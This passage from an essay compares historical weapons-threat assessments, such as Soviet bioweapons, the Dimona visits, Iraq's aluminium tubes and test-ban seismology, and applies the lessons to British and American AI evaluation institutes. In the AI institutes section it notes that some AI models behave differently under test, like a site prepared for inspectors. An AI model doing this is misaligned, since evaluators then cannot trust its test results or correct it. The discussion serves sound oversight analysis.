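By the mid-to-late 1980s Davis and his colleagues firmly believed that the Soviet Union had a substantial secret programme, although they had little detail about its weapons. They met a lot of scepticism, some of it from academic scientists. In 1979 anthrax had killed dozens of people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and Matthew Meselson, a leading molecular biologist at Harvard, found that plausible. A team he led to the city in 1992 found that the victims had been downwind of a military site. Meselson had misjudged the American accusation about Sverdlovsk, but he had good reason to doubt another, that Soviet allies were spraying toxins in South-East Asia, because the yellow spots offered as evidence were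 largely bee droppings.

Outsiders could also see little of the Soviet programme. Smithson points out in *Factors in illicit bioweapons programs* that bioweapons facilities have few distinctive external features and that their equipment also has peaceful uses. Many of the Soviet sites also made medicines or veterinary products. The weapons scientists lived in closed cities that maps did not show, and few knew the full extent of the work even in their own institutes. Zilinskas (2016) adds in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today’s Russia* that the managers who later talked about the programme had never been cleared to learn how the leadership made its main decisions.

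An American weapons programme would probably not have uncovered any of this, because the United States had the relevant expertise but no one inside the Soviet programme. It already had people who could imagine what the Soviet Union might be doing, since, according to Leitenberg, virtually every line of Soviet research after 1972 followed one visible in the American programme before 1969. American scientists also led the world in genetic engineering, the main new technique in the Soviet programme. Zilinskas writes that Soviet biology was so far behind that its scientists used the promise of weapons to get the new methods into their laboratories.

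That changed in late October 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a major Soviet institute, defected to Britain. Davis says that he and his superior saw from the first message that Pasechnik was describing a strategic programme, one that could change the outcome of a war. They spent months questioning him with colleagues including David Kelly, a microbiologist from Porton Down, Britain's defence laboratory. Britain had made no biological weapons for more than thirty years, though it had continued defensive research. Its scientists could still tell that Pasechnik was credible and explain to ministers what his account meant, which fits the understanding view better than the frontier view.

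In January 1991 Davis joined a small American and British team that visited four Soviet sites in two weeks. The hosts banned video, insisted on taking any photographs themselves and used up time with speeches. When the visitors asked for light in a dark test chamber, the hosts said the bulb was missing, and one of them grabbed Davis's torch. Davis thought explosions had dented the chamber's door. The hosts said workmen had hit it with a hammer while fitting it, but the visitors did not believe them. The visitors' training helped, but they also already had a good idea of what each site was for.

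Experts can also overestimate a threat. In his interview, Davis praised the Soviet Union for putting biological weapons on intercontinental missiles. Leitenberg, who worked with Zilinskas on a long history of the programme, found no evidence that the Soviet Union had such a warhead.

By this time Western leaders were listening, and American and British officials, including President Bush and Prime Minister Thatcher, pressed the Soviet government as many as fifteen times between May 1990 and July 1991. Mikhail Gorbachev, who knew about the programme, kept denying it. His successor, Boris Yeltsin, admitted it in 1992 and agreed to open the military sites, but Russian negotiators dragged out the talks until they ended in 1996. Three military laboratories were still closed to outsiders in 2014, and Leitenberg wrote that nobody could know whether they were still working on weapons. American and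 British expertise cannot make up for that lack of access.

The Soviet Union, which led the world in these weapons, also misjudged its rival. Smithson reports that managers told new recruits they were defending against an aggressive American programme. Soviet intelligence never found such a programme after 1971, because none existed. In late 1991 Soviet visitors toured the old American plant in Arkansas and saw rusting machinery. Davis believes that hardliners among them still persuaded Yeltsin that the United States could restart production within months, a claim Davis calls nonsense. Some of these officials may have wanted an excuse to keep their own programme, but their experience of making the weapons did not give their leaders a better picture of the other side.

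### The visits to Dimona

In 1957 France secretly agreed to help Israel build a nuclear complex at Dimona, in the Negev desert. A reactor makes plutonium inside its uranium fuel, but to use the plutonium in a bomb, a country also needs a chemical plant to separate it from the used fuel, a process called reprocessing. The complex included a six-storey underground reprocessing plant, which very few people in either country knew about.

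In December 1960, an American intelligence committee correctly reported that Israel's nuclear project included a reprocessing plant and was for weapons, according to Burr and Cohen (2024) in *1960 Intelligence Report Said Israeli Nuclear Site Was for Weapons*. Yet all the known American estimates from the next few years treated reprocessing as something Israel had yet to decide on. Cohen and Burr (2025), in *How Israel Deceived the U.S. and Built the Bomb*, call this a mystery, unless the information was restricted to a few officials.

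American scientists visited Dimona eight or nine times between 1961 and 1969 (historians have given both figures). The United States was the leading nuclear power and had been separating plutonium for bombs since 1944. Three senior government experts went in January 1965, including Floyd Culler of Oak Ridge, a leading specialist in reprocessing. None of the teams found the underground reprocessing plant, which suggests that experience at the frontier is not enough to judge a threat.

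The Americans who visited Dimona could see only what their hosts showed them. *How Israel Built a Nuclear Program Right Under the Americans' Noses* (Cohen and Burr, 2021) reports that before the 1965 visit, the State Department asked for at least two days on the site, full access to the reactor and its operating records, and independent measurements to check how much plutonium the reactor had made. Levi Eshkol, the Israeli prime minister, refused, saying the Americans must come as invited guests, not inspectors. They got ten hours on a Saturday, and the hosts ended the visit before they had seen inside every building. Staff at Dimona spent weeks before each visit preparing to deceive the visitors. Anonymous Israelis told the journalist Seymour Hersh that the visitors saw a fake control room.

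How far a visit that finds nothing should reassure a government depends on the chance that the visitors would have found something:

$$\text{odds after} = \text{odds before} \times \frac{P(\text{nothing found} \mid \text{hidden plant})}{P(\text{nothing found} \mid \text{no plant})}$$

The odds are the chance that there is a hidden plant divided by the chance that there is none. Each $P$ is the probability of finding nothing if the statement after the bar is true. Suppose an official thinks a hidden plant is as likely as not, so the odds before the visit are 1. If there is no plant, the visitors will certainly find nothing, so the bottom of the fraction is 1.

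Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that a country has a hidden plant. If inspectors can go anywhere and would find such a plant nine times in ten, a visit that finds nothing cuts that chance to about 9 per cent. If the hosts control the tour and the inspectors would find the plant only one time in ten, the chance falls only to about 47 per cent. These figures are invented, but the difference between the two results shows the value of access. Repeating the controlled tour adds little, because the hosts can hide the plant in the same way each time.

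The visitors overestimated their chance of finding a plant. The 1965 team reported that the visit was a satisfactory basis for judging the site despite the restrictions. The 1966 team was more careful. It admitted a "bare possibility" that the reactor had made about 3 kilograms of plutonium since the last visit, and recommended that American intelligence watch the whole country for a hidden plant.

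In February 1967, Israeli sources told the American embassy that Israel had finished or was about to finish a reprocessing plant at Dimona, and was six to eight weeks from a bomb. The team that visited Dimona in April reported flatly that there was no such plant, though it is unclear whether the team knew of the tip. About a month later, as war with its Arab neighbours approached, Israel assembled its first nuclear devices.

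Cohen and Burr put most of the blame on American intelligence, which never learned what France had agreed to supply, and on political leaders who would not fight for proper inspections. They also think the scientists were too trusting. Israel presented Dimona as a step towards nuclear power stations, although it was a small country with little money and had not approved a plan to build any. Seeing the weakness in that story takes some scepticism about Israel's motives more than knowledge of reactors.

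Some people outside the teams had that scepticism. Robert Webber, a physicist and the embassy's science attaché, suspected a military purpose and insisted that the inspectors were greatly mistaken to discount it. Henry Kissinger, then a professor of government at Harvard, told American diplomats after a private visit to Israel in January 1965 that the country was already building nuclear weapons. The record does not show how he reached this conclusion. Neither man had been shown the underground plant, but they had also not taken the ten-hour tour designed to reassure the inspectors.

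President Johnson did not use his considerable leverage over Israel to get better terms. The findings were also convenient because officials could pass them to Egypt's president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, to calm fears of an arms race. Leaders in Washington listened to their experts in this case, perhaps too readily.

### Iraq's aluminium tubes

After the 1991 Gulf War, American agencies discovered that Iraq had been much closer to a nuclear bomb than they had thought, and they did not want to underestimate it again. In 2001 they learned that Iraq was trying to buy high-strength aluminium tubes. The CIA concluded that Iraq wanted them for the rotors of uranium centrifuges. Specialists at the Department of Energy, which was responsible for American work on centrifuges, thought the tubes were more likely meant as bodies for small artillery rockets.

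The Energy Department was right. The WMD Commission's *Case Study*, part of an official inquiry into American intelligence, says that the tubes had the same dimensions and material as those in rockets that Iraq had declared to international inspectors in 1996. The Union of Concerned Scientists adds the Energy experts' argument that a centrifuge programme would also need hundreds of thousands of other special parts, and that there was no sign Iraq was buying them. According to Brookings' *Technical Difficulties*, the department also checked the claim that Iraq was paying a premium for the tubes, and an American manufacturer quoted a higher price than Iraq had negotiated.

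The case of Iraq's aluminium tubes is strong evidence that practical experience improves judgement, but the experience did not have to be at the frontier. The United States had built and tested centrifuges, but it cancelled its large centrifuge plant in 1985 and was still enriching uranium by diffusion, the older method, in 2002. The best commercial centrifuges were in Europe and Russia. An international group of centrifuge experts advising the IAEA reached the same conclusion as the Energy Department.

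The CIA pointed out that everyone agreed the tubes could be used in centrifuges. That was true but not very informative, because what mattered was how well each explanation fitted the tubes. The formula from Dimona works here too. Suppose an analyst initially thinks a nuclear purpose is four times as likely as a rocket. Suppose also that a rocket programme would order exactly these tubes nine times in ten, and a centrifuge programme one time in twenty. The odds of a nuclear purpose then fall from 4 to 4 × 0.05 / 0.9, or about 0.22, a probability of 18 per cent, so even this analyst should have concluded that the tubes were probably for rockets.

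Many analysts instead treated the match with Iraq's rockets as a cover story. The WMD Commission says their theory was almost impossible to disprove.

The Army's National Ground Intelligence Center, the government's official specialists in conventional weapons, judged that the tubes were poor choices for rocket bodies. This made the CIA's analysts more confident, since rockets were the center's subject. A minister who consulted the experts would have heard two confident but opposite answers, and would have needed advisers who could work out why they differed.

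The State Department's small intelligence bureau came closest to doing that. It accepted the Energy Department's technical judgement on the tubes and was the only agency to reject the wider conclusion that Iraq had restarted its nuclear weapons programme. The Energy Department agreed with the wider conclusion, partly because of reports that Iraq was seeking uranium from Niger, which turned out to rest on forged documents. Knowing how centrifuges worked did not help its specialists decide whether a document was genuine.

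In October 2002 the agencies voted on the question for a National Intelligence Estimate, their joint assessment. According to the Institute for Science and International Security (2003), roughly ten agencies had one vote each, so the Energy Department's vote counted no more than any other, even though the department had developed centrifuges. The CIA won a majority, but the dispute continued until the invasion of Iraq. Brookings writes that the Energy Department's analysts were "effectively shut out" of the process.

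In its July 2004 report on what had gone wrong, the Senate Intelligence Committee found that the information available at the time had indicated the tubes were for rockets (Kerr 2004, *Iraq Intelligence Failures*). The committee called the CIA's first reports of its tests on similar tubes "misleading and, in some cases, incorrect". It found no evidence that the administration had pressed analysts to change their judgements, and the WMD Commission agreed. But three Democratic senators wrote that officials' public statements and repeated requests to revise assessments had amounted to pressure.

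A better estimate may not have changed much. Vice President Dick Cheney had said before the estimate was finished that Iraq was developing nuclear weapons, and Congress, rather than the administration, had asked for the estimate. The CIA had told senior officials that the agencies disagreed. Secretary of State Colin Powell also knew of the disagreement when he presented the tubes to the UN as evidence in February 2003. Several agencies outside the Energy Department's control had misread the tubes, but some people who heard both readings had already made up their minds.

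### The British and American AI institutes

Nobody yet knows which government's assessment of the AI threat is more accurate, but we can already see what each government's experts can do with their knowledge.

Britain's AI Security Institute and the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation both test the most advanced models. The American body recently became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Transformer puts its budget at about a sixth of the British institute's, and the Associated Press puts it at an eighth. The estimates differ mostly because Transformer counts a temporary loan.

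| | British institute | American center |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly funding | About £66 million | $10 million, plus a loan worth about $5 million a year |
| Staff | Over 100 technical staff | Less than a third of the British total |
| Access to models | Voluntary, including early access to Anthropic's Mythos | Voluntary |
| Findings in public | Weaknesses listed in OpenAI's and Anthropic's own reports | No assessments published since June 2026 |
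| Leadership | An interim director from September 2025, formerly at the signals intelligence agency GCHQ | Two directors gone between April and July 2026, then an acting head |
| Power to make companies act | None | None |

Transformer reports that people in Washington widely regard the American center's technical staff as among the strongest there. Its head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, used to lead alignment research at OpenAI. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are also based in the United States. If being close to the frontier made governments better at judging threats, the American government would be the best placed in the world to judge them.

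In April the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he became director of the US center. Transformer attributes this partly to the administration's dislike of Anthropic. His replacement, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months (Bennet 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). Arvind Raman, who runs the center's parent institute, has been acting head since. In May the Commerce Department took down a web page about the center's testing agreements with xAI, Google and Microsoft, and in June the administration stopped the center from publishing its assessments of models.

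The center also had only a peripheral role in the decision to block Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. Fall reportedly received a briefing on what the technology could do, but Transformer attributes the outcome to a struggle among people with access to the president, including the chief of staff, Susie Wiles, the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and the former AI adviser David Sacks. The decision may still have been right.

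British evaluators have better connections in government. Jade Leung, the institute's chief technology officer, is also the prime minister's AI adviser, and the institute works with the National Cyber Security Centre. According to Transformer, these connections appear to give the institute more influence across government than its American counterpart has. However, the institute cannot make an American company delay a release.

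Published findings are good evidence that the British institute is skilled, but weaker evidence that the American center is not. The company reports that credit the British institute with finding weaknesses list none from the American center, and a larger, more experienced team would be expected to find more. But companies choose what to print, and the American center may have reported weaknesses privately.

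Google DeepMind's presence in London helps the British institute hire, so Britain is an imperfect example of a country without a frontier developer. But the institute has also recruited from OpenAI, Anthropic, universities and safety organisations, and many of its recruits took a pay cut. The comparison still suggests that a government with authority over frontier companies also needs to listen to its own evaluators.

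Officials disagree about how to give the American center more influence. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that a House committee approved a bill in June to establish the center in law, which would make it harder for an administration to eliminate. In October, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* reported a plan to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House, where they would work for two of the president's advisers. A White House official said the move was needed because of coordination problems with the Commerce Department. By November, the center's officials had been told to report informally to a White House office, according to the Associated Press.

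Supporters of the change think the center's findings will reach the president sooner and that the center may get more money. Critics fear officials will alter or bury findings to suit the industry. Both outcomes are plausible. In 2002 the Energy Department's analysts had too little influence, which is an argument for bringing evaluators closer to decisions. But they could dissent on the record because they worked for a separate department, and investigators later knew from that dissent that the government had been warned.

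Some AI models behave differently under test, so a model that passes may be like a site that passed because its hosts had prepared for the visit. The visitors to Dimona had this problem, and more authority would not solve it. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, told the Associated Press that older tests look only at the final result, such as whether an AI agent booked the right flight. An evaluator who does not examine each step can miss a serious mistake.

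The terms the State Department wanted at Dimona in 1964 would suit AI evaluators quite well. Evaluators would need enough time with a model before its release, access to the version without its safeguards, records of how the company trained it, and the freedom to run tests the company had not seen. It takes experts to draw up such terms and to use the information they yield. But Eshkol rejected good terms, and a company can do the same as long as its cooperation is voluntary.

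## Whether a state can negotiate and verify limits without building the technology

A treaty can entitle inspectors to the access that Israel refused the American visitors to Dimona, but its negotiators have to know what inspectors will need to see, how a cheating state might hide it, and what instruments outside the country can detect. On the frontier view, only people who have built the technology know these things. The nuclear test ban talks are a good check on that claim because they ran on and off from 1958 to 1996 and involved countries with and without the bomb.

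A nuclear explosion also leaves traces that other countries can measure. A test in the atmosphere scatters radioactive dust, and an underground test shakes the earth, sometimes strongly enough for instruments on another continent to record it. Seismology developed through the study of earthquakes, so a country can have expertise in it without having nuclear weapons.

### The system that scientists designed in 1958

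In 1954 fallout from an American nuclear test contaminated a Japanese fishing boat and killed one of its crew, and pressure for a test ban grew. President Eisenhower wanted scientists to agree on a monitoring system before diplomats discussed a treaty. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, objected that stopping tests was a political matter, but he gave way, and a Conference of Experts met in Geneva from 1 July to 21 August 1958.

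Eight countries sent scientists, but only the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain had nuclear weapons. Attending did not give the others much influence. Scoville writes in *Policing a Nuclear Test Ban*, an article in a CIA journal, that the Czechoslovak, Polish and Romanian delegates only presented papers that the Soviets had apparently prepared.

The scientists agreed fairly easily on how to detect tests in the air and at sea. Control posts would record the blast's pressure waves and radio pulse and collect radioactive dust. The West also wanted to use aircraft, which had been better at collecting fresh samples. The Soviet delegates resisted for several weeks, and Scoville thought they feared spying. They then accepted flights by each country's own aircraft with foreign observers on board.

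Underground tests were much harder to monitor. Only one fully contained underground nuclear explosion had taken place, the American Rainier test of September 1957, which had a yield of 1.7 kilotons, equal to about 1,700 tons of TNT. According to *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* (Richards and Zavales, 1996), about ten earthquakes a day send out waves as strong as Rainier's. A monitoring system therefore has to detect explosions and distinguish them from earthquakes.

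The only method the experts accepted for telling explosions from earthquakes used the first movement of the ground. An explosion pushes rock outwards in every direction, so the ground at every distant station should move up first. In an earthquake, blocks of rock slip past each other, so the ground moves up first at some stations and down first at others. The Western experts wanted at least five stations to record a clear first movement. Weak signals get lost in background noise, so identifying smaller explosions takes more stations.

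Two young American physicists, Richard Latter and Harold Brown, calculated that identifying 90 per cent of one-kiloton events would take about 650 stations. The Soviets proposed 100 to 110. William Penney, who had led the British bomb project, suggested a five-kiloton target instead, with 160 to 170 stations on land and about ten ships. The conference adopted his plan.

Scoville reports a suggestion that each post might need about 30 specialists, or roughly 5,000 people in total. At the time, seismologists worked at only a few tens of institutions worldwide. The countries that had mastered the bomb were short of the seismologists they needed to control it.

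The conference also left open the political question of how to decide which sites to inspect. About a tenth of the five-kiloton events would remain unidentified without an inspection. The Soviets expected about 20 such cases a year and the Americans about 100. The West wanted every suspicious event to lead to an inspection, while the Soviets wanted each case decided by a commission in which every member would have a veto.

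### New data and a big hole

The United States set off more underground explosions in October 1958, in the Hardtack II series. In January 1959 its negotiators told the Soviets that the Geneva plan was weaker in light of the new data and would probably work only for explosions above about 20 kilotons. James Fisk, who had led the Western experts, told American officials that the new data were considerably more reliable than those from the Rainier test, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation Among Principals of Geneva Test Group*.

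The new data suggested that Rainier had a seismic magnitude of about 4.06, not 4.25. Magnitude measures the strength of the waves on a logarithmic scale, and small earthquakes are much more common than large ones. If a bomb of a given size makes weaker waves than people thought, many more earthquakes could be mistaken for it. Carl Romney, an Air Force seismologist, told Congress that 700 to 3,000 earthquakes a year might be indistinguishable from a five-kiloton explosion, including 100 to 500 in the Soviet Union and China. Richards and Zavales write that the true number for those two countries was about zero.

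The second setback was theoretical. Albert Latter and colleagues at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked for the Air Force, proposed that a country could muffle a bomb by exploding it in a huge underground cavity. In a tight hole, the blast crushes the surrounding rock and sends out strong seismic waves. In a large enough cavity, the pressure on the walls is too low to deform the rock permanently, so it springs back and much weaker waves escape. Latter calculated that this could weaken the signal by a factor of up to 300, which would make a 300-kiloton bomb look like a one-kiloton bomb.

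The theory was right in principle, and American experiments with chemical explosives in cavities supported it in 1960, though they pointed to a smaller factor. *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), a report by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, put the factor at about 70 for slow vibrations and only 7 to 10 for fast ones. Its analysts did not think anyone could secretly dig a cavity big and strong enough to muffle an explosion of more than ten kilotons. The Americans found the digging difficult even in the open. By 1965 they had spent more than $3.2 million preparing to test the idea with an explosion of a tenth of a kiloton, and had not started on the cavity.

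The cavity theory is the best evidence in this case for the frontier view, because nuclear physicists thought of a way to cheat that the conference had not discussed. Latter, who opposed a ban, and Hans Bethe, who supported one and had led the theorists at Los Alamos during the war, both defended the theory in Geneva, so it was not only a trick to stop a ban.

### Experts who disagreed by nationality

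Soviet, American and British scientists met again in November 1959 to discuss the new data. Barth found in *Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations* that the Soviet and American scientists took opposite sides on every disputed question. They argued about which seismograph was better, whether the cavity theory was sound, and which readings to use.

The dispute about readings had large consequences. Each side drew a line through the data from the same few American explosions, to show how magnitude rises with yield, $Y$, in kilotons:

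- The American line was $M = 3.65 + \log_{10} Y$.
- The Soviet line was $M = 4.2 + \tfrac{2}{3}\log_{10} Y$.

For a one-kiloton explosion, $\log_{10} Y$ is zero, so the Americans expected a magnitude of 3.65 and the Soviets 4.2. The Americans concluded that 25,000 earthquakes a year were at least as strong as a one-kiloton explosion, and the Soviets eventually said 3,000. The Soviets got their higher magnitude partly by leaving out stations at distances where the earth's structure weakens seismic waves. The American statistician John Tukey accused them of distorting the numbers.

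Later research gave a seismic magnitude of 3.92 for a one-kiloton explosion in wet rock in Nevada, almost exactly halfway between the two sides' figures. For the main Soviet test site it gave 4.45, higher than even the Soviets had argued. Barth found no sign that either government had told its scientists to distort the data. The data were so sparse that honest scientists could interpret them in their own side's favor.

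The Soviets soon had a hint that the strength of the waves depended on the site. In March 1960 they set off 660 tons of TNT underground in Kirgizia (now Kyrgyzstan) and reported waves as strong as those from a five-kiloton nuclear explosion in Nevada. Latter would not believe this without more details. *The Seismic Signal Strength of Chemical Explosions* (Khalturin, Rautian and Richards, 1998) says the Soviet report makes sense now that seismologists understand the difference between the regions. The Soviet Union had not yet carried out an underground nuclear test, but its engineers had learned something from ordinary explosives about seismic waves that the leading bomb-makers did not know.

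The Americans got their own evidence in December 1961, when Gnome, a three-kiloton test in New Mexico salt, made stronger seismic waves than a five-kiloton test in Nevada. The test also showed that they still had much to learn, because their instruments put the explosion about 130 kilometres underground when its actual depth was 350 metres. The proposed rules would have classed it as an earthquake.

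By 1963 the remaining dispute was over how many inspections to allow on Soviet soil. Kennedy wanted eight to ten a year and Khrushchev offered two or three. They settled for the Limited Test Ban Treaty, which banned tests in the air, in space and under water but not underground, and relied on each side to monitor the other with its own instruments. The nuclear powers then carried out more than 1,500 underground tests over about thirty years.

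Better seismology might not have saved a complete test ban, because Kennedy also lacked enough support in the Senate. In the early 1960s, the Pentagon increased government funding for seismology more than thirtyfold, and the United States equipped about 125 seismic stations around the world. Richards and Zavales conclude that by the late 1960s monitoring was as good as the Americans had wanted in 1963.

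### How Nevada's rock made Soviet bombs look bigger

In July 1974 President Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limited underground tests to 150 kilotons. Seismology had little influence on the limit. According to *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993), the American arms control agency had recommended 75 kilotons and Nixon proposed 100 in Moscow, but the defence secretary insisted on at least 150. Stations outside the Soviet Union could easily detect explosions of any of these sizes, but had difficulty measuring how big they were.

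Seismologists estimate yield from the formula

$$m = a + b\log_{10} Y$$

Here $m$ is the magnitude of the fastest waves, averaged over many stations, and $Y$ is the yield in kilotons. The constants $a$ and $b$ come from explosions of known yield. The United States knew the yields of its own tests, mostly in Nevada, and of some French tests in the Sahara, but of hardly any Soviet ones.

Nevada is a poor model for the main Soviet test site, near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan. The rock deep below Nevada is hot and possibly partly molten, and it absorbs much of the waves' energy. Below Semipalatinsk the rock is old, cold and solid, and carries the waves well. Khalturin and colleagues give published constants for both places:

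- Nevada: $m = 3.92 + 0.81\log_{10} Y$
- Semipalatinsk: $m = 4.45 + 0.75\log_{10} Y$

Suppose the Soviets exploded exactly 150 kilotons, the legal limit. The logarithm of 150 is 2.176, so the magnitude would be 4.45 + 0.75 × 2.176, or 6.082. An analyst who used the Nevada constants would then work backwards:

$$\log_{10} Y = \frac{6.082 - 3.92}{0.81} = 2.669$$

This gives a yield of about 467 kilotons, so a legal test would look like one at three times the limit.

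The same reasoning works for any site. If a site adds a bias $d$ to the magnitude, the true relation there is $m = a + d + b\log_{10} Y$. An analyst who ignores $d$ calculates an estimate, $Y_{est}$, from $m = a + b\log_{10} Y_{est}$. Setting the two equal and cancelling $a$ gives

$$\log_{10} Y_{est} = \log_{10} Y + \frac{d}{b}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad Y_{est} = Y \times 10^{d/b}$$

At 150 kilotons, the gap between the two published lines is 0.40. Dividing by 0.81 gives 0.49, and 10 to the power 0.49 is about 3.1, which matches the example. The table shows the effect of subtracting too small a correction.

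| Correction subtracted | Bias left over | A 150-kiloton test looks like |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.40 | 467 kilotons |
| 0.20 | 0.20 | 265 kilotons |
| 0.35 | 0.05 | 173 kilotons |
| 0.40 | 0 | 150 kilotons |

American officials had evidence long before the treaty that the Nevada formula could overestimate yields. In 1965 they exploded 80 kilotons in Alaska, where the rock also carries waves well, and the formula put the yield at 300. When the treaty's limit took effect in 1976, the Air Force began reporting Soviet tests well above 150 kilotons, and the Carter administration complained privately to Moscow. In 1977 the Air Force's scientific reviewers unanimously agreed that the estimates needed correcting. Evernden and Marsh (1987), in *Yields of US and Soviet nuclear tests*, say the government chose a correction of 0.2 magnitude units, although the evidence already pointed to at least 0.40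 for Semipalatinsk.

According to van der Vink and Paine, the reviewers wanted to be fairly sure they were not underestimating Soviet explosions. That aim is reasonable for planning a defence but a bad basis for an accusation, because it makes compliant tests look like violations. The Reagan administration repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations.

Officials also misused the random error that remains after any correction. They described their estimates as accurate to within a factor of two, and told Congress that a test measured at 150 kilotons might have been 300. Van der Vink and Paine put the chance of such a large error at less than one in 40. A 300-kiloton test would be just as likely to measure above 600 kilotons as below 150. Since nobody can predict the error, it gives a cheating government little protection, especially over many tests.

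### The measurements of 1988

In May 1988 the Office of Technology Assessment concluded that the Soviet tests were consistent with the 150-kiloton limit. Depending on the method, about ten of more than 200 Soviet tests since 1974 seemed to exceed it, but so did about as many American tests when analysts measured them the same way. For the six largest tests at Semipalatinsk between 1976 and 1986, independent seismologists had estimated yields of 140 to 176 kilotons, averaging about 153. Evernden and Marsh got a higher average, about 175 kilotons for the five largest, but did not regard this as proof of cheating. The government's constants were secret, so outsiders could not check its calculations exactly.

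President Reagan wanted to replace seismic estimates with a method called CORRTEX, in which technicians lower a cable into a hole about ten metres from the bomb. The shock wave crushes the cable from the bottom up, and the speed at which the cable shortens shows how powerful the explosion was. The government said CORRTEX was accurate to within a factor of 1.3. The Office of Technology Assessment thought seismologists could do as well once they had measured a few Soviet explosions of known yield. Administration witnesses called the Office's study flawed but gave Congress no technical evidence.

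In August and September 1988 each country let the other measure an explosion at its test site. In Nevada, CORRTEX measured the American explosion at 155 to 163 kilotons, over the limit, while the Soviets' distant seismic stations indicated 140. The State Department said the test was legal. The Soviet news agency TASS headlined its story "American CORRTEX Registers American 'Violation'".

The two governments then agreed on new rules for checking tests, and the Senate unanimously approved the treaty on 25 September 1990. The original treaty had required each side to share the yields of two past explosions from every distinct testing area, but only after ratification. The United States had delayed ratification partly because it could not measure Soviet yields accurately, and the delay kept it from getting data that would have helped it do so.

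Van der Vink and Paine blame officials who wanted to keep testing and used uncertainty as an excuse. Neither was neutral, since van der Vink had directed the congressional study and Paine worked for the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group that supported a test ban. Still, their explanation fits the record better than a shortage of knowledge does. In 1979 the Soviets accepted an American proposal for a seismic station in Obninsk, Russia, but the United States then withdrew the equipment under its own export controls. A few years later, scientists supported by the Council set up stations near the Soviet test site.

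Experience with bombs helped the Americans. It gave them explosions of known yield and the idea that a cavity could muffle a test, and it helped them judge what a cheating state could learn from a small test. But it gave them no knowledge of the rock under Kazakhstan. For that they needed seismologists, local measurements and a government willing to accept the findings.

A formula calibrated at one test site can also underestimate yields at another. After India's tests of May 1998, American and other seismologists used the Semipalatinsk formula to estimate a combined yield of 12 kilotons, while Indian scientists had announced about 60. In *On Yields of May 11, 1998 Indian explosions*, Sikka (2009) argues that the rock at the Indian site resembles granite in the Sahara and Nevada. Sikka's formula for that granite raises a 12-kiloton estimate to only about 31, so the case for 60 also depends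 on other measurements, many of them Indian. Sikka worked for the Indian government, and outsiders without access to the site cannot settle the matter.

### Sweden and Norway

The skills that settled the Soviet case belonged mainly to earthquake scientists, so countries without the bomb could acquire them. The Norwegian seismologist Ringdal (1987) writes that non-nuclear and non-aligned states first took an active part in the technical talks in 1962, when the negotiations moved to a committee of eighteen nations. Sweden was one of these states.

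Sweden's defence research institute (FOA) began studying how to build a nuclear weapon in 1945. Sweden gave up on building one during the 1960s and signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968. The institute then applied some of its expertise to disarmament. It built a group of linked seismometers at Hagfors, in western Sweden, and its scientists advised the country's diplomats.

In 1976, on a Swedish initiative, the disarmament committee in Geneva set up a Group of Scientific Experts to design a worldwide monitoring network. Scientists from FOA chaired the group for most of the next twenty years. They had governments exchange data in large trials, so that diplomats would know what a network could do before they had to agree on a treaty.

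This design work proved useful when governments negotiated the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty between 1994 and 1996. The treaty's network has 170 seismic stations, about as many posts as Penney had proposed, and its 50 main stations can detect much weaker events than the planners of 1960 expected to detect with all 170 of theirs. The treaty has never come into force because several countries whose ratification it requires have not ratified it.

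Seismic waves can show that something exploded, but not whether the explosion was nuclear. Some underground nuclear tests leak radioactive xenon, and Swedish researchers at FOA developed a machine that collects and measures it. After North Korea's first test, in 2006, a Swedish team took one of these machines to South Korea and detected xenon from the explosion.

Norway is a better example than Sweden of a state without the technology, because Sweden's weapons research trained people and built an institute. In 1985 Norwegian and American scientists set up NORESS, an advanced group of seismometers in southern Norway. That June the foreign ministry invited disarmament delegates from many countries to see it, according to NORSAR (1993), the Norwegian institute that ran it. Ringdal (1989) estimated that NORESS could detect an explosion of a tenth of a kiloton at Semipalatinsk, thousands of kilometres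 away.

Norwegian recordings also helped to estimate yields. In 1989 a Soviet journal published the yields of many past explosions. Van der Vink and Paine report that Norwegian measurements existed for four of the recent ones, and that all four fell within a factor of 1.3 of a single line relating the measurements to yield, the same accuracy as the Americans' figure for CORRTEX. Four tests are a small sample, and the Norwegians could not have drawn the line without the Soviet yields. Americans had also helped to build the equipment. A country without a bomb could be excellent at measuring explosions, but to estimate yields it still needed one of the testing countries to share some figures.

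### Finland and chemical weapons

Finland has never had a chemical weapons programme, but in the early 1970s its government began paying chemists to develop ways of checking a ban that diplomats were still discussing. The chemists published handbooks on how to take samples and identify nerve agents and the substances they break down into. When governments agreed on the Chemical Weapons Convention two decades later, inspectors could start from tested methods. The project became VERIFIN, an institute at the University of Helsinki. It is one of the laboratories approved to analyse samples for the convention's inspectors, and it has trained chemists from many developing countries.

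A chemist identifies an unknown substance by comparing its measurements with those of a known one. The Finnish chemists therefore sometimes had to make tiny amounts of dangerous chemicals, which the convention allows for purposes such as protection. Their work supports the understanding view, because they did not need to know how to produce tonnes of nerve gas or load it into shells. But they could not have learned that work from books alone.

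### Checking a warhead without seeing it

Verifying the dismantlement of nuclear warheads is harder because their designs are secret. A country that let foreign inspectors look inside a warhead could teach them how to build one, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids nuclear states to help others do that. But if inspectors see only a sealed box, they can't tell whether it contains a warhead.

From 2007 Britain and Norway worked together on ways to verify the dismantling of nuclear weapons. In a 2009 exercise in Norway they swapped roles, with Norwegians playing the owners of a nuclear weapon and British specialists playing inspectors from a country without any. The weapon was a mock-up with a radioactive source inside. The inspectors followed it through each stage of dismantling, using seals, cameras and radiation detectors, while the hosts controlled where they could go and what they could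 see.

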